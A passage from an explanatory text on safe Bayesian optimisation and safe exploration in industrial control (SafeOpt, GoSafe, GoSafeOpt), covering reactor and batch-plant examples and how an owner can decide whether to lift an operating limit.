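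Evolutionary operation can also get stuck at a local optimum. At 2 units of heat, the batch plant earns less if the heat goes slightly up or down, so the method leaves it there and never finds the better product at 8. In the reactor, the method goes too far, because each small increase in coolant temperature improves conversion and leads it past 303.2 K. *EVOP Design of Experiments* (2003) keeps changes within the limits of the factory's control plan, which would prevent this but also means that the method can't test a strategy beyond those limits. Evolutionary operation can still cheaply measure the slope at a limit, and its deliberate changes give the plant's logs some of the coverage that off-policy evaluation needs, though only near the present settings.

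### Growing a set of safe settings

*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that is in effect a mathematical version of widening in steps. SafeOpt needs at least one setting known to be safe and a cap L on how quickly safety can change from one setting to the next. It also uses a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that makes a prediction for every setting and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The uncertainty is larger for settings unlike those already tested.

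Let ℓ(x) be a cautious lower estimate of the safety margin at setting x, and h the smallest acceptable margin. SafeOpt adds a new setting x′ to the safe set if some setting x already in the set satisfies

ℓ(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ h

Suppose h is 0 and the margin can change by at most 2 per unit of x. If the lower estimate at setting 4 is 6, every setting up to 7 is safe, so the algorithm can test 7. If the lower estimate at 7 is 1, the safe set extends to 7.5, and if the lower estimate at 7.5 is 0.4, it extends only to 7.7, because the steps shrink as the hazard gets closer.

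From the settings in the safe set that might be the best or might enlarge the set, SafeOpt tests the one whose outcome is most uncertain. Sui and colleagues prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, it never tests an unsafe setting and comes as close as desired to the best setting it can safely reach. They tried it on film recommendations and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where an unsafe setting may cause the patient pain.

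But on a single scale, the algorithm can't cross an unsafe gap, however narrow. Suppose 7 is safe, 8 is unsafe and 9 is safe. To certify 9 from 7, the margin at 7 would have to be at least 4. The margin at 8 would then be at least 2, so 8 would be safe, contradicting the assumption. With several settings to adjust, the search can sometimes go around an unsafe region, but not if unsafe settings surround the known safe ones. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm with the same information could prove that any setting outside the reachable set is safe.

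The proof also depends on how SafeOpt calculates its lower estimates. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), Fiedler, Menn and colleagues object that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation replaced the calculated width of the uncertainty band with a rule of thumb, such as two standard deviations. Programmers did this because the calculated bands are often so wide that the search can't expand. But the rule of thumb voids the guarantee. When Fiedler and colleagues ran SafeOpt 10,000 times with the two-standard-deviation rule on a randomly generated test function, 2,862 runs tried at least one unsafe setting.

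The safety of one proposed variant depends on the cap L and a bound on the measurement noise. Engineers can at least discuss L in physical terms, as the fastest rate at which a margin could shrink, but they can't safely estimate it from the plant because every measurement used for the estimate must already be safe.

### Jumping to a separate safe region

*GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) crosses gaps between safe regions by intervening during a run when necessary. This is possible because a plant takes time to get into trouble, which SafeOpt ignores. The algorithm first runs SafeOpt from the known safe settings. It then varies the starting conditions to learn from which states those settings can still keep the plant safe. Finally, it tries settings outside the safe set and monitors the plant. If the plant reaches the edge of the states known to be recoverable, a backup takes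 over. If the run finishes without a takeover, the new setting is safe and becomes the start of another SafeOpt search.

Baumann and colleagues tested this on a Furuta pendulum, in which a rotating arm has to balance an upright pole hinged to its end. The algorithm tuned two numbers in the controller. After 20 trials in the first stage and 100 in the second, it began to try settings elsewhere, and the backup cut most of those trials short. Eventually it found a second safe region, and the pole never fell. On this machine, crossing the gap took more than a hundred extra trials and produced a controller only slightly better than any in the first region.

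GoSafe becomes impractical when more than about three numbers describe the plant's state. In *GoSafeOpt*, Sukhija, Turchetta and colleagues (2022) remove its resource-intensive second stage. They use the fact that if a safe run passes through a state, the same controller will be safe from that state again, however the plant gets there. Every safe run therefore provides many states from which the plant has a proven way to recover. This assumes that the measured state includes everything that affects recovery, and a vessel with an undetected crack, for example, may not recover as it did before.

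Sukhija and colleagues tested two methods of tuning a controller, SafeOpt and GoSafeOpt, on a simulated robot arm reaching for a target. Each method had 20 runs of 200 trials. SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting controller because the better controllers lay in a separate region of settings. GoSafeOpt found that region and came within 0.007 of the best score on a grid of settings, inside the tolerance of 0.1. About 99.9 percent of its 4,000 trials were safe.

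They then used a real arm that had to follow a path close to a wall. The algorithm adjusted the arm's stiffness in three directions, each between 0 and 1.2 times the manufacturer's value, starting from 0.6. In three runs of 50 trials, the arm never broke its safety limit, and it followed the path better than with a SafeOpt variant that had the same number of trials. In two of the directions, the best stiffness was 1.2 times the manufacturer's value, the highest allowed. As with the pump at its cap, a better value may lie beyond the limit. Even if all 150 trials were independent, the absence of failures would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 2 percent. The experiment also doesn't prove that the algorithm crossed a gap, because Sukhija and colleagues couldn't show that the arm had separate safe regions.

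Both methods guarantee finding the best setting only if the plant can reach it without the backup taking over on the way. Suppose the reactor tank must stay below 400 K. With coolant at 307 K, the tank has a stable hot state below that limit, but a cold tank is full of unreacted chemical, which would overheat it before it settled. The backup would have to step in, and the algorithm would record the setting as a failure. Starting with a warm tank and dilute feed might avoid this, but an engineer would have to devise that startup procedure.

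Jumping between regions has not become standard. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) proves only that its method finds the best setting within the reachable set. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) and *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) also confine every test to settings believed safe. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which concerns mobile networks, notes that a poor starting set and cautious exploration can leave the search stuck near where it began.

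All of these methods tune a few numbers. A neural network may have thousands or millions, so engineers can't use SafeOpt to tune its whole policy, but they can sometimes reduce a strategy to a few adjustable numbers. For the office building, these might be the lowest water temperature and the hour when the chiller starts storing cold.

### A smaller or expendable plant

Engineers don't have to avoid failures that would do little damage. Baumann and colleagues also ran a method on their pendulum that only discourages failures. In one run, it found a controller about as good as GoSafe's in 28 trials and dropped the pole 10 times. In another, it took 18 trials and dropped the pole 7 times. Those drops were well worth accepting on a pendulum. Companies can similarly run the complete strategy without a narrow envelope on a pilot plant, a retired machine or an uncrewed aircraft whose loss they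 could accept. Heating a single pot of product with the equivalent of 8 units would show whether the batch sells for 100 or comes out scorched.

Size can change the result, however. A tank's volume grows with the cube of its width and its wall area only with the square, so a small tank has more wall per litre and loses heat more easily. A 1-litre copy of the 100-litre reactor has about 4.6 times as much wall per litre. If the feed still replaces its contents once a minute and each square centimetre of wall carries heat equally well, the heat balance becomes

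100X = 4.6(T − Tc) + 0.478(T − 350)

The S-shaped curve on the left never rises by more than about 1.8 per degree. In the large tank, the right side rises by 1.48 per degree, which is shallow enough for the line to meet the curve in three places and produce the jump. In the small tank, it rises by about 5.1 per degree, so the line always meets the curve only once. Conversion in the small tank is 3.5 percent at a coolant temperature of 304 K, and no coolant temperature makes it jump in that tank or in any copy smaller than about 44 litres. Engineers who tested a controller on one of these copies would learn something about the chemistry, but would not see the benefit or the danger of the hot regime at 304 K.

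They could restore the jump by cooling only about a fifth of the small tank's wall, so that each litre loses heat at the same rate as in the large one, but they would have to know that heat loss needed to match. Other differences would remain, since a stirrer mixes 1 litre much faster than 100, and a large tank may have hot spots that a small one never develops. Some strategies have no small version. For example, testing a plan that balances twenty chillers against one another takes roughly twenty chillers.

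### Simulation checked against the plant

A simulator can run the full strategy without risk. But a good match with past records is weak evidence that it will be accurate at new settings, as in Chien's cooling project, and a saving in simulation may not appear on the real plant, as in Darmstadt. A simulator is useful as a test only if its predictions could turn out wrong, and the engineers should write them down before the plant runs.

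The best predictions to check are those on which rival models differ. For the reactor, one engineer might fit a smooth curve to the conversions at 290, 295 and 300 K, while another uses the equations for reaction rate and heat. Both models match the restricted trial, but at 303 K the curve predicts 16.5 percent conversion and the equations predict 21.3 percent. Raising the coolant temperature limit by three degrees would therefore be enough to choose between them, and only the equations predict the jump in conversion beyond 303 K. Checking a model can require a much smaller widening of the limits than trying the strategy.

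Simulators can also be used in a more limited way. Sukhija and colleagues used one to find suitable ranges for their algorithm's parameters, then fine-tuned most of those parameters in careful experiments on the real arm. An error in the simulator could still mislead the search, but the experiments on the arm might reveal it.

This approach does not cover hazards that the model leaves out. A simulator of the office building that includes chillers, pumps and weather but not moisture will never predict dripping pipes, even though its other predictions may match a trial at 6 °C perfectly.

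### Brief excursions

Some strategies need to cross a limit only for a moment. In the inactive catalyst example, engineers could test nearly the whole strategy by permitting the one burst of heat that the limit blocked.

The question is how far the plant can go and still come back. GoSafeOpt contains a rule for this, which engineers can also use by hand. It allows a run to continue only while

safety margin of a recorded recovery ≥ L · (distance from the recorded state + possible movement before the next reading)

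Suppose a tank has a customary limit of 85 °C and a physical limit of 95 °C. In an earlier test, the backup took over at 88 °C and the temperature peaked at 89, 6 degrees below the physical limit. If each extra degree at takeover raises the peak by at most one degree, L is 1. If the tank can warm by 2 degrees between readings, the excursion may continue to 92 °C, 4 degrees above the recorded takeover state. If the tank reads 92 and warms to 94 before the backup acts, it will peak at 95 at worst. A successful recovery from 91 would give the engineers a second recorded state to work from. On the real robot arm, the program checked a simplified version of this condition 100 times a second and steered the arm away from the wall at least once.

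An excursion is a poor test of damage that builds up. Sukhija and colleagues exclude such damage from their guarantee, because two stretches of a run can each be harmless alone but do too much harm together. Ten minutes at a flow of 6 would confirm the pump's earnings but barely wear the pipe. The engineers would have to run the pump at that flow for longer and then inspect the pipe. An excursion also cannot test a strategy that works only if it stays beyond the limit. A few minutes of water at 3 °C would test the chiller but store almost no cold in the building.

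### When no test can reach the strategy

Sometimes the benefit and the hazard both lie beyond an unsafe gap, no small plant behaves like the large one, and nobody trusts the simulator in that range. The owner still has to decide whether to lift the limit, and keeping it can also cause a loss. In plant A, where 8 units of heat remove the impurity, an owner who keeps the cap of 4 forgoes 55 on every batch, or 55,000 over a thousand batches. That loss is easy to ignore because it will never appear in an accident report. In plant B, where the same heat scorches the product, an owner who lifts the cap because of the controller's prediction is relying on a claim that no trial has tested.

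Suppose the owner can try one batch at 8 units and go back if it fails. If p is the probability that the plant is of type A, the trial is worthwhile on average when p times the gain exceeds (1 − p) times the loss. The break-even probability is the value of p at which the two are equal.

| What a failure costs | Smallest p that justifies the attempt |
|---|---|
| One scorched batch (45 less than usual) | 0.08% |
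| A vessel worth 10,000 | 15% |
| A vessel worth 100,000 | 65% |

Refusing to try the strategy would be hard to defend if the worst outcome is one scorched batch, but if the main vessel could be lost, the owner needs good reason to think the strategy works. The restricted trial doesn't provide one, so it has to come from elsewhere, such as the chemistry or experience at another factory. The middle row shows why a cheap vessel is useful for testing, provided that the result applies to the large one.

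A reasonable procedure would run as follows.

1. Look for a weaker version of the strategy that a test can reach. Water at 4 °C may store enough cold to be worth having, although the batch plant has no such halfway option.
2. Write down the worst failure, including harm to people outside the company, and whether anyone could undo it. If people could be seriously hurt, the owner's profit is the wrong measure, and the limit should stay until somebody finds a test.
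3. Calculate the break-even probability before asking anyone how likely success is, so that nobody can adjust the estimate to fit.
4. Ask for evidence from outside the restricted trial. If people who know the plant can't defend a probability above the break-even figure, keep the limit.
5. If they can, allow one run on one unit, with a sensor for each hazard on the list and a date on which the old limit returns unless somebody renews the permission.

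If the limit stays, the engineers should record the strategy as untested, not failed, and note what would justify reconsidering the limit. A new sensor, a cheaper vessel or a better model of the reaction could lead to a wider trial, but only if somebody remembers that the restricted trial didn't test the strategy.
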